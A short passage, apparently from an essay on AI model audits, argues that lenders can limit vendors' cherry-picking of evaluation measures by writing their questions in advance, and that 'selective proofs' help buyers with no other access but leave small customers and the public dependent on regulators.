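The critics' objection is strongest when the vendor chooses the measure after seeing the results. The lender can prevent this by writing its questions before the vendor seals the model and requiring an answer to each, even if that answer is "fail" or "refused". This doesn't help small customers that have to accept the vendor's standard contract, or members of the public, who have no contract. Both depend on a regulator that can ask its own questions and read the documents.

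Whether a selective proof is an improvement therefore depends on what it replaces. It helps a lender that would otherwise get only a brochure, but a regulator that already has access to the documentation and data would be worse off accepting a proof instead.
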